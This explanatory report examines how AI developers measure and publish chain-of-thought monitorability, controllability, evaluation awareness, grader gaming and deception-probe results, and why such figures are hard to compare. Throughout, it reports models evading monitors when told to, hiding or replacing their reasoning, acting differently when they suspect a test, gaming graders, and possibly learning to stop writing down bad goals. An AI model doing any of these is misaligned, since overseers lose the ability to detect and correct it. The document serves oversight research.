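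OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes avoid detection by its monitors when told to. It released the model anyway, on the grounds that Astra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. The short *Safety overview* (2026) published with the model lists the decline as one of its seven points. This disclosure is roughly what Korbak and colleagues had asked for, and it also shows that their request does little to constrain a developer. OpenAI wrote that it would let monitoring get worse only up to a certain point unless it found other ways to show that its models are aligned, but it gave no figure for that point.

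### Controllability

OpenAI also reports controllability, for which lower scores are better. It first did so in the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

OpenAI uses CoT-Control, a suite of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain keywords, writing only in lowercase, or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction. For Astra, OpenAI reported only results on the question-answering tasks, which it says correlate strongly with results on the full suite.

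In one example, a physics question came with an instruction to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters throughout the reasoning. GPT-5.5 Thinking spent much of its reasoning discussing whether to obey and then broke the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote mostly symbols to avoid letters, but it also failed. Astra followed the instruction from the first word. All three models answered correctly. In another example, the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then answered correctly.

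Longer chains of thought are harder to control, so a model can look more controllable just because it writes less. OpenAI therefore compares chains of similar length. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction.

Measured controllability depends heavily on the test. The UK AI Security Institute measured 93% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI measured 60.9% for Astra. The gap between the two models is about 45 percentage points in both sets of results, but a reader who compared the institute's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's figure for Astra would think that controllability had risen by only 13 points.

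Astra's controllability increased more over the course of reinforcement learning than that of earlier models, and OpenAI is still looking for the cause. It is fairly confident that direct grading of the chain of thought is not responsible, and quite confident that architecture changes are not. It found that the increase goes along with Astra's greater ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning. One possible explanation is that a model that needs its written reasoning less is freer to fill it with something else, as Astra did with the desk and the mug.

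*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) tested 12 models on several kinds of control instruction and on six of OpenAI's monitorability tests. The relationship between controllability and monitorability depended on the instruction and the test, so a developer that publishes only one of these measures omits information the other would provide.

### The same tests at other companies

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 includes a section on the chain of thought, which covers Anthropic's controllability evaluations, results on OpenAI's monitorability suite, and findings from the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic also notes that Mythos 5's reasoning text is somewhat denser and contains more jargon than that of earlier models. Anthropic and OpenAI have now run the same published tests on their own models, which is the closest thing to a shared internal indicator.

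Using the same suite doesn't make companies' results directly comparable. A company can run the suite on a competitor's model only if the competitor exposes the full chain of thought. For its December study, OpenAI compared its models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a DeepSeek model, all of which exposed theirs. Newer Claude models return only summaries, so a reader comparing Astra with Mythos 5 has to rely on each company's own figures. A fair comparison would require both companies to use the same monitor and prompt and to report results at the same chain lengths.

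The choice of monitor can change the score. OpenAI found that larger models generally make better monitors, and that reasoning models monitor better at higher effort. If each company used its own strongest model, part of any gap between their scores would come from the monitors. A developer that upgrades its monitor can also report a higher score for a model that has not changed. OpenAI avoids this in its Astra card by scoring Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol together.

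The public version of the suite is also smaller than the one OpenAI uses. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), researchers ran the open-source tests on two of Google's open-weight models, Gemma and DiffusionGemma, and found similar monitorability in both. DiffusionGemma drafts and refines whole blocks of text instead of writing one token at a time. The public suite has only one outcome-property dataset, however, and DiffusionGemma did not misbehave on it, so the researchers had nothing to score there. OpenAI's suite for Astra also includes three outcome-property environments from its GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI expects missing cases to become more of a problem as better-aligned models misbehave less in tests.

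The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash partly because GLM-5.3-Flash exposes its full chain of thought. It is also close to Beam in size and can run at several levels of reasoning effort. The report found that the two models scored about the same on the process tasks and on one of the intervention tests. Smaller developers can make this kind of direct comparison with open-weight models, but the companies with the most capable closed models cannot make it with each other's models.

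Metrics with similar names can be calculated differently. *The First Few Tokens Matter* reports g-mean, the square root of sensitivity times specificity, for outcome-property tests. The monitor that scored 0.72 in the coding example would score about 0.85 on this metric.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a "monitorability score" from a different benchmark, MonitorBench. For intervention tests, the score is the share of successes that the monitor attributes to the change, divided by the minimum share that the change must have caused, and capped at 1. In the hint example, the hint caused at least 40 of 70 answers, so a monitor that attributed 20 of them to the hint would score 0.5. A monitor that attributed all 70 to the hint would score 1, but it would score 0 on g-mean² if it also attributed answers to a hint in the runs that had none.

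*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a different, less resource-intensive measure, in which a prompted model rates existing reasoning for legibility and coverage without an intervention. It captures how readable the reasoning is by default, and the researchers warn that it does not account for a model that changes its reasoning strategically.

### Counting remarks about tests and graders

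Developers also count how often certain thoughts appear in the chain of thought. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, with Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol writing the final turn and another model simulating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models.

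This matters because OpenAI used the same replay as evidence that Astra is better aligned. OpenAI's monitor classed 53% fewer of Astra's actions as seriously misaligned than GPT-5.6 Sol's, a category that includes deleting cloud data without permission. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned that it might be in a test, the reduction was about 57%. It should have shrunk if Astra had behaved well only because it suspected a test. This is somewhat reassuring, but the exclusion removes only the tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra writes down less than GPT-5.6 Sol.

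OpenAI also tracks "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. If the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test result, OpenAI calls it oversight gaming. Anthropic drew a similar distinction for Mythos 5 between nominal and exploitative grader awareness, but it looked for evidence mainly in activations, while OpenAI looks in the reasoning text. If a model thought about its grader without writing that down, Anthropic's figure would rise and OpenAI's would not.

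OpenAI is also still changing its measure. OpenAI's previous card used another name for oversight gaming. Six days after publishing the Astra card, the company rewrote the section and removed a comparison chart to reduce confusion. It warns that its figures for metagaming during training may not be comparable with those in earlier cards.

### Did graders see the reasoning?

A low rate of worrying remarks in a model's reasoning is reassuring only if training did not teach the model to leave them out. Developers have started to disclose whether training might have done this, partly because they found mistakes. Anthropic (2025) updated its Opus 4.5 system card that December to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. It reported exceptions for later models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*,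 from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, collects these exceptions.

In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed chains of thought to the signal that scores the model in a small number of training episodes, mostly late in training. Anthropic later reported a separate error that had exposed the reasoning in about 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that had gone unnoticed for a long time. These cases show that a company can state a policy of not training on the chain of thought and break it without knowing.

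OpenAI made a similar mistake. It ran a new system for detecting this kind of exposure on past training and found that graders had received the chain of thought in part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories. OpenAI argued that the harm was probably small because the exposure had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected training.

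A reviewer at Redwood Research who saw a draft mostly agreed. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* also explains how both pieces of evidence could hold while something important went wrong. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or about 15 of every million trajectories, the model mentions in its reasoning that it wants power, and the grader penalizes it only there. The graders' average scores would barely change, but over a very long training run the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. Its monitorability score could stay the same because its reasoning would still reveal most of what it did, yet developers would have lost their evidence of the bad goal. The reviewer thinks this is unlikely and puts the chance that training suppressed evidence of this kind at perhaps 3%.

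Whether such a small share could matter depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which it keeps secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change the reasoning. In all but one, the grading affected more samples than in any released model, and the reasoning did not change in the ways OpenAI measured. The reviewer found this convincing for those properties, but less so for rare admissions of bad goals. He estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern he would have had without it, and added that a reader who suspected OpenAI of selective reporting would not find it convincing at all. OpenAI had added answers to his most important questions before it published.

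Anthropic's 8% is more than five times OpenAI's 1.5%, but these figures alone don't show that Anthropic's models were harmed more. The harm also depends on how strongly the reasoning influenced each company's graders and how much training the percentages represent.

Training can also spoil the reasoning without direct exposure. Redwood Research points out that new models sometimes learn from the outputs of older ones and could inherit their habits. Pressure on a model's final answers can also spill over into its reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds another cause, a reward that fails to capture what the developer wanted. OpenAI's assurance about Astra covers only direct grading of the chain of thought, so it does not rule out any of these causes. The Redwood reviewer thinks they could easily have done more damage than the small amount of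 accidental grading, and that companies or activists would be mistaken to focus too much on preventing that grading alone.

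## When can two reported figures be compared?

Whether two figures can be compared depends on what a reader wants to conclude from them, even when both are shares of a training run, like Anthropic's 8% and OpenAI's 1.5% for accidental grading. The conditions are loosest for checking whether two teams agree about one model. They get stricter, in roughly this order, for judging whether a company's new model is worse than its last, whether models at different companies are changing in the same direction, and which company's model is worse today.

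| Comparison | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| One model, measured by two teams | Both teams test the same version on the same transcripts, define the property the same way and count it in the same unit |
| Successive models from one developer | The developer keeps its tests and method fixed, and measures the method's error rates again on each model |
| Direction of change at several developers | Each developer's own series meets the conditions for successive models, and the indicators concern the same property |
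| Absolute levels at several developers | The developers use the same tests, and either the same method or error rates accurate enough to correct for the difference |

### Two laboratories with the same true rate

Most readers want to compare absolute levels, but this is hard when laboratories use probes with different error rates. In an invented example, laboratories A and B each have a model that shows some property, such as unverbalized evaluation awareness, in 1% of transcripts. Each laboratory runs a probe on 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 have the property. Both probes catch 80 of those 100. A's probe also flags 5% of the other 9,900 transcripts, or 495, while B's flags 1% of them, or 99. A therefore publishes a rate of 5.75% and B publishes 1.79%. A's published rate is about three times B's, although the property is equally common in both models, and 86% of the transcripts that A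 flagged are false alarms.

If the laboratories also publish their error rates, a reader can undo the distortion. Call the true rate p, the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate a and the flagged rate f. Real cases add p × d to the flagged rate, and the remaining transcripts add (1 − p) × a:

f = p × d + (1 − p) × a = a + p × (d − a)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (f − a) / (d − a)

The corrected figure for A is (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 0.75 / 75, or 1%. For B it is (1.79 − 1) / (80 − 1) = 0.79 / 79, also 1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

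The correction works only if the error rates are right. Suppose A measured its 5% false-alarm rate on an older batch of transcripts, and the true rate on the new batch is 4%. A now flags 80 + 396 = 476 transcripts, or 4.76%, and the formula gives (4.76 − 5) / 75, or about −0.3%, which is impossible for a share of transcripts. If the true false-alarm rate is 6% instead, A flags 6.74% and the formula gives 2.3%. An error of one percentage point can push the estimate below zero or to more than twice the true value. The detection rate matters much less when the property is rare. If A's probe actually caught only 60% of cases, the corrected figure would still be 0.73%.

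To get an answer between 0.5% and 1.5%, A would have to know its false-alarm rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. Because of sampling error alone, A would need roughly 13,000 transcripts known to lack the property. For a property with no ground truth, such as evaluation awareness, nobody can confirm that any transcript lacks it.

Developers rarely publish the detection and false-alarm rates that the formula needs. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits showed evaluation awareness, mostly unverbalized. In real coding sessions inside the company, the rate was about 0.3%, or seven turns out of roughly 2,700. If we assume the real sessions contained no evaluation awareness, we can use 0.3% as the false-alarm rate, but the detection rate is still missing. The corrected rate in the audits would be 8.1% if the detection rate were 90%,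 and 14.7% if it were 50%.

Anthropic also warns that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes situations, which its audits tend to use. With a false-alarm rate of 3% and a detection rate of 50%, the corrected rate would be 9.8%. Another 9.4% of the audit turns showed ambiguous signs that Anthropic did not count as awareness, and counting them would raise the published figure to 17%. The gap between audits and real use is large enough to remain under most of these choices, but the rate in the audits is uncertain.

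### Thresholds set at a percentile

The definition of some indicators sets their level. To monitor the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic recorded the highest activation of each chosen SAE feature on each transcript, and flagged the transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set of reference transcripts. It used the same rule for Claude Opus 4.8, a model released between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The rule is a sensible way to choose transcripts for closer reading.

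However, the share of flagged transcripts can't measure change between models if the developer resets the threshold for each model to the 99th percentile of its calibration transcripts, because 1% of those transcripts exceed that threshold by definition. Suppose a model suspects a test in 100 of 10,000 calibration transcripts and its successor does so in 2,000. The developer would flag 100 transcripts for each model. Doubling the feature's activation on every transcript wouldn't change the share either, since the threshold would also double. If a reporting rule asked every developer for a share calculated this way, they would all report about 1%.

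A percentile can still show a difference between two sets of transcripts from one model. If 3% of the training transcripts exceed the threshold, the feature is more often highly active in training than in the calibration set. But if the property becomes more common in both sets, the share of training transcripts above the threshold may not change.

The method works better when the calibration transcripts are known to lack the property. Then the 1% that are flagged are all false alarms, and the flagged share of other transcripts can rise above 1% as the property becomes more common. Researchers can build such a set for a probe that detects harmful requests, because a harmless request stays harmless whichever model reads it. Evaluation awareness is a state of the model, so a calibration set that lacks it for one model may not lack it for the next.

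### One model, two teams

Even measurements of the same model, which should be the easiest to compare, can conflict badly. Boxo and colleagues found that deception probes did no better than chance on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect scores for a deception probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model of the same family and size. The score in *Rift* is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 1 even when trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested on lies about another.

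The two teams used different transcripts, and the *Rift* researchers concede that their probe may have learned to recognise the single template used to set up every subject's lies. The teams therefore probably measured different things, so the conflict is not evidence that either made a mistake.

Some choices that look minor have large effects on reported figures. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and finds that the design of the system prompt explains 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the training data, the layer or the way of combining tokens does. Two teams could therefore use the same model, layer and data and still publish very different results because they worded a prompt differently.

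The comparison also shows roughly how much a team can gain by choosing a probe after seeing the results. Picking a single probe for all kinds of deception raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while picking the best probe for each kind after the fact raised it by 0.108. The researchers conclude that organizations should match probes to the kinds of deception they worry about. The gap also gives readers of a system card a reason to ask how many probes the developer tried.

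The unit of counting can matter as much as the probe. The 7.6% for Mythos Preview is a share of turns. Anthropic also counted by conversation and found some unverbalized awareness in 28.7% of them. Most complete audits contained some, partly because investigators sometimes talked openly about the test at the end. An outside team that found such awareness in 30% of conversations would roughly agree with Anthropic, but its figure would be about four times the published 7.6%.

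Anthropic's probe and verbalizer agreed only weakly on Mythos Preview, and its methods later agreed only weakly on Mythos 5. Since one team's methods can disagree this much on the same model, a disagreement between two teams is weak evidence that either was careless.

Finally, both teams have to test the same version of the model. Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.8 and studied the internals of several early versions of Mythos Preview. It expected the Opus 4.8 results to hold for the final model, and they may well. But an outside team with full access to the released model would still be testing a slightly different model, and could not tell whether a discrepancy came from the model or the method.

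### Successive models and a frozen method

The obvious way to keep a method fixed is to reuse the same probe and threshold. Shire and Kim (2026) tested how well this works in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless ones. They then ran the same prompts through an updated version of the model, without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates of open-weight models and repeated the test for two of them on a second dataset, giving 18 cases.

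The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer that checked only AUROC would have thought the probe was fine. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but many more harmless prompts exceed the old threshold.

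The false-alarm rate rose most when Shire and Kim went from the raw version of Mistral-7B to the version trained to follow instructions. The detection rate also rose, from 40% to 79%. If 1% of a developer's test prompts were harmful, this probe would have flagged 1.4% of all prompts before the update and 15.8% after it, even though the prompts were identical. Between two instruction-following versions of Mistral-7B, both rates fell. Detection dropped from 74% to 37%, and the false-alarm rate dropped to about a twentieth of its previous value. On the same hypothetical test, the flagged share would have fallen from 1.7% to 0.4%.

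Most updates from one instruction-following version to another changed the rates less. This is only weak reassurance for a developer comparing two finished products, because Shire and Kim also changed the prompt format between their two batches of tests and so do not attribute the difference to the kind of update. Their models were also much smaller than the most capable closed ones.

In all nine cases of the first batch, setting a new threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target without any new labels. The detection rate can still be different after this partial repair, and measuring it requires labelled harmful prompts.

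Sometimes a developer can't reuse a probe on another model. A probe has one weight for each number in an activation, so it fits only models whose activations have the same length. Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because the length differed. In such cases, the developer can keep only the procedure fixed, by training the new probe on the same kinds of transcript, choosing the layer and the threshold by the same rule, and measuring the error rates again.

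Even the layer is hard to keep the same across models. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained deception probes at every layer of four sizes of Gemma 3. The best layer was 31% of the way through the smallest model, 97% through the next, and 48% and 44% through the two largest, though the uncertainty covered most of each network. A rule such as "use the middle layer" would therefore suit some models better than others. The rule is also vague, since Anthropic describes a layer about two thirds of the way through Mythos Preview as "a middle layer". Counts of active features are even harder to compare, since they depend on the model's size and architecture and the size of the SAE's dictionary.

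Developers also improve their methods, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5, which makes each new card better but harder to compare with earlier ones. Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8 show that even a small change can make figures incomparable. The company tested how well its probes could tell simulated audits from real coding sessions. For audits built from real sessions, about 30% of transcripts scored no higher than the median real session, compared with the 50% or so expected if the probes could not tell the two apart.

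This kind of figure is more robust than a flagged rate because it needs no threshold and would stay the same if every activation in the next model were twice as large. But Anthropic had made what it calls relatively minor changes to its auditing pipeline, so it warned that the exact figures were not comparable and said only that the results were roughly in line with those for Opus 4.7. A developer that wants to change its method and keep its figures comparable over time could run the old and new versions on one model and publish both results.

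### Do trends survive where levels do not?

The formula implies that the flagged rate rises whenever the true rate rises, provided that the probe's detection and false-alarm rates stay constant and it flags real cases more often than others. Under those conditions, readers can infer the direction of a change in the true rate from the published figures alone, but not its size. In the example of the two laboratories, if the true rate doubles from 1% to 2% at both, A's published figure rises by 13%, from 5.75% to 6.5%, while B's rises by 44%, from 1.79% to 2.58%.

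A change in a published figure reliably indicates the direction of change in the true rate only if the error rates stay constant. If A's false-alarm rate had fallen from 5% to 4% in the same period, its published figure would have fallen to 5.52% even though the true rate doubled. In Shire and Kim's experiments, routine updates often changed the false-alarm rate by more than one percentage point.

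A change in the detection rate can hide a trend too. Suppose a model lies in 10% of its answers and its successor lies in 20%, and the probe's false-alarm rate is 1% for both. If the detection rate falls from 90% to 45%, the share of answers the probe flags goes from 9.9% to 9.8%, and a reader would conclude that the rate of lying had not changed.

Probe accuracy is likely to change as models grow, but the direction is hard to predict. Boxo and colleagues found that deception probes worked better on larger models. Kumar at first seemed to find the opposite. On clean data, the probes were nearly perfect at every model size, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. When the answers came in unusual styles, such as pirate talk or slang, the probes did worse on larger models, and no better than chance on the largest.

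Kumar then added four of the eight styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The average score recovered to 0.979 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 on the 27-billion-parameter model, so the apparent effect of size came from the narrow training data. Two developers with identical models could report opposite trends if only one of them had trained its probes on varied writing.

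Which of two models has the higher figure can depend on the test, even when one team measures both with the same method. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 mentioned being in a test more often than Opus 4.7 in a sabotage evaluation (26.3% against 21.7%), but less often in a second test that asked models to continue earlier work (1.2% against 3.4%).

A trend reported by several developers is more informative than a trend in one developer's figures. If several companies using different methods all reported a rise in evaluation awareness, the rise could be false only if their measurement errors had shifted in the same direction. This could happen if larger models represent evaluation awareness more distinctly, because every company's probe would then detect it better.

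### Does the figure measure what its name suggests?

The correction formula also assumes that the examples a probe learned from were correctly labeled as deception or evaluation awareness. The evidence on whether deception probes measure what they are meant to measure (their construct validity) is not encouraging.

In Kumar's main dataset, a system prompt told the model to answer questions honestly or to lie. In 29–41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction. The probe scored these cases just like the real lies, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 on the 4-billion-parameter model. It had apparently learned to recognise the instruction to lie, whether or not the model followed it. Kumar points out that the signal could still reflect an intention to deceive, but could also be a simple reaction to the type of prompt.

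Kumar then tried the same probes on a benchmark in which a model's stated answer contradicts its own apparent belief, which is closer to the kind of deception people worry about. The AUROC was 0.217, 0.215, 0.753 and 0.147 from the smallest model to the largest. A score below 0.5 means the probe usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive. If developers published a "deception rate" from such a probe, a more honest model could have a higher rate.

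Probes may fail to transfer because they rely on superficial features of their training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that the directions their probes weighted most heavily seemed to encode features specific to the training source. A few other directions represented the contrast more abstractly and worked on new datasets. When a language model used examples to pick out those directions, the probes recovered 78% of the lost performance on a test about reporting insider trading, but only 25% on a test about deliberate underperformance. This uneven recovery means that a probe's error rates on one test are a poor guide to those on another, let alone in real use.

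Developers have run into the same problem in closed models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which studies how to detect requests to misuse Google's model for cyberattacks, concludes that changes in the data remain a difficult problem for both probes and language models used as classifiers. Many of its results have such large error bars that the researchers could not recommend a single probe design.

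The same question about a verbalizer applies to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 figures for awareness of graders. The company ran the verbalizer on tens of thousands of reinforcement learning episodes. In about 5% of them, it found signs that the model was thinking about a grader, though the prompt had not mentioned one and the model had written nothing about it. In about 0.1% of episodes, the model's reasoning text openly speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. The two figures count different things, so they do not show that the text reveals one case in fifty.

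But most of the 5% may be only nominal awareness. The closer match is with exploitative awareness, which the verbalizer pipeline found in about 0.5% of episodes. However, that 0.5% includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, and Anthropic says the figure depends somewhat on the wording of the judge's instructions. So even though all three figures come from one system card, readers can't divide 0.5 by 5 to get the exploitative share, or 0.1 by 0.5 to get the share the model put into words.

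If the verbalizer is right, the model often thinks about graders without writing it down, and the reasoning text is a weaker safeguard than it seems. If the verbalizer is detecting something that merely accompanies grading, it can't make up for the gaps in the text. Anthropic has some confidence that the verbalizer is not just inventing the signs, but it doesn't trust the method to give precise rates.

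Steering results are similarly ambiguous. When Anthropic suppressed the directions for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8, the model deceived people and left out important information more often. The company tentatively suggests that the model is somewhat more honest when it is aware of being tested. But the steering also made the model's writing worse, and one of the control directions reduced its remarks about being tested roughly as much as the evaluation-awareness directions did. As with Opus 4.5, some of the effect may come from disturbing the model.

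Many of these judgements also come from other Claude models. In the Opus 4.8 assessment, Claude models summarised training transcripts, acted as investigators in the audits and scored the results. Models from one family may miss the same things, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated judges.

### What the published figures leave out

A developer's choice of what to publish can create a trend by itself. Suppose a developer tracks 20 indicators that drift up and down at random. From one model to the next, about ten of them will improve. If the developer reports mainly those ten, readers will see steady progress, and every published figure will be accurate.

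Summaries can also hide the evidence behind them. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, examines OpenAI's "Medium" risk rating for GPT-4o's persuasive ability. The model's text had only marginally crossed the threshold, and its voice had stayed in the low-risk range. A reader who compared this label with another model's would miss both facts. Samadi argues that readers need to know what the developer tested, what it compared the result with, how it set the threshold, and whether safeguards were active. Reports of internal indicators should also give the model version and the probe's error rates.

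Some systems have no figures of their own. OpenAI released o3-pro without a separate system card and referred readers to the card for o3, which uses the same underlying model. It also did not repeat its safety evaluations for the "pro" version of GPT-5, which uses extra computing power for parallel reasoning, because it considered the ordinary version's results strong proxies. That may be reasonable for many tests, but a rate measured on one chain of thought does not describe a system that produces several. If a model wrote something worrying in 3% of its chains, and a system ran ten independent chains for each question, about 26% of questions would produce at least one such chain.

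## What would a common reporting template require?

Developers could close many of these gaps by filling in the same form for every result they publish. Existing forms cover ordinary tests, in which testers judge a model by its answers. The most detailed one, for tests of dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology, is a useful starting point because its designers had to solve some of the same problems, such as how a company can document a test without revealing secrets.

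### A template for chemical and biological tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. They based their draft on faults they had seen in published system cards, then revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

| Group | Number of criteria | Examples of what a developer has to publish |
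|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards in place, and the prompts and tools used |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, its uncertainty, and the number of runs |
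| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what evidence would have changed it, and how long staff had to consider the results |

Some criteria are alternatives. For example, three apply only if people grade the answers and three only if a model does.

A developer earns 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 if it supplies only the stated minimum, and 0 otherwise. For example, reporting only that a model scored 47.3% on average earns nothing on the criterion for uncertainty. Adding a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5% earns half a point, and also stating that the average comes from ten runs earns the full point.

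The points measure only how completely the developer describes the test, so a badly flawed test could still earn full marks. McCaslin and colleagues also count only what appears in the system card, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that readers could find in the benchmark's original paper.

A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that party's statement about them. Internal indicators would need a similar rule, because a full description of a probe can reveal something about a model's design. To prevent empty answers, McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague questions, such as whether the developer describes how it made the test, with specific ones, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key. Five people then used a nearly final version to score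 two system cards, and their feedback led to further clarifications.

### What three companies left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cards came out in the spring of 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed at the time. Two of the researchers scored most of the tests independently, and then all three researchers settled disagreements together. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them.

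Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one company on at least one test, and eight were fully met. No single test met nearly as many. The best-documented test for o3 partly or fully met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best for Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. The companies could therefore have improved their reporting a lot just by copying each other. For example, all three used a version of the same virology test, but only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

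No company even partly met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight three of the missing items: an example question with an answer, a full account of how testers elicited the model's best performance, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. They suspect that companies worry about helping attackers, giving away commercially valuable methods, or letting test questions leak into later models' training data. But a company can black out the dangerous parts of an example, and publishing a single question reveals little of a test.

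Missing details can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which looks like no progress. It disclosed that the models had to pick one correct answer from a list, but not how this format might affect the result. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which a model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1.

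Three system cards are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues accept that others might score them differently. They have the impression that system cards have become more detailed.

### Templates for audits and test scores

A test result also depends on who ran the test and under what conditions, which is the subject of Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*. They want auditors to follow three principles throughout a report: justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge the limitations. They also list six features that auditors should describe:

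- the auditors' expertise and background
- what they evaluated
- how they evaluated it
- their access to the model and their resources, such as time and computing power
- how the auditors were chosen and who paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on AI models from 2023 to 2025, giving each feature 0, 1 or 2. The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated and 1.15 for how they evaluated it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how auditors were chosen and paid. None of the reports included obsolescence criteria, which specify the changes to a model that would make a result no longer hold. These criteria are especially important for probe results, because an ordinary update can multiply a probe's false alarms.

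In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) designed a short summary for a single model. It has fields for the kinds of input and output tested, the languages tested, scores on capability and safety tests, and outside risk assessments. When they filled it in from public documents for Qwen3-4B-Base, Gemini Flash 2.0 and OLMo 2, the field for outside assessments was blank for all three. The safety field was blank for Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemini Flash 2.0, and for OLMo 2 it held a single average over six datasets.

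In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) instead built software that gathers published scores and marks what is missing. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. It files each score by benchmark family, collection (if there is one), benchmark, part of the benchmark and scoring rule, so that readers don't confuse scores that share a name. For each score, it shows whether the settings needed to rerun the test are available, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether other reports of the same result disagree.

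At least one of the basic settings needed to rerun the test was missing in 96.5% of cases. Ghosh and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider. For these pairs, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers had supplied none. For 98.2% of all model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the software's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Outsiders can run most of these tests themselves, but for an internal indicator of a closed model, there is usually no second score to reveal a problem.

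None of the four templates was built for internal indicators. STREAM covers benchmarks in one field, and the format that Dhar and colleagues propose has no place for an internal measurement. Audit cards come closer, because auditors must state whether they had black-box access (outputs only) or white-box access (activations, gradients or weights). Ghosh and colleagues list "contamination, gaming & awareness" among the things to consider before a test, so they treat awareness as a threat to the test rather than something to measure.

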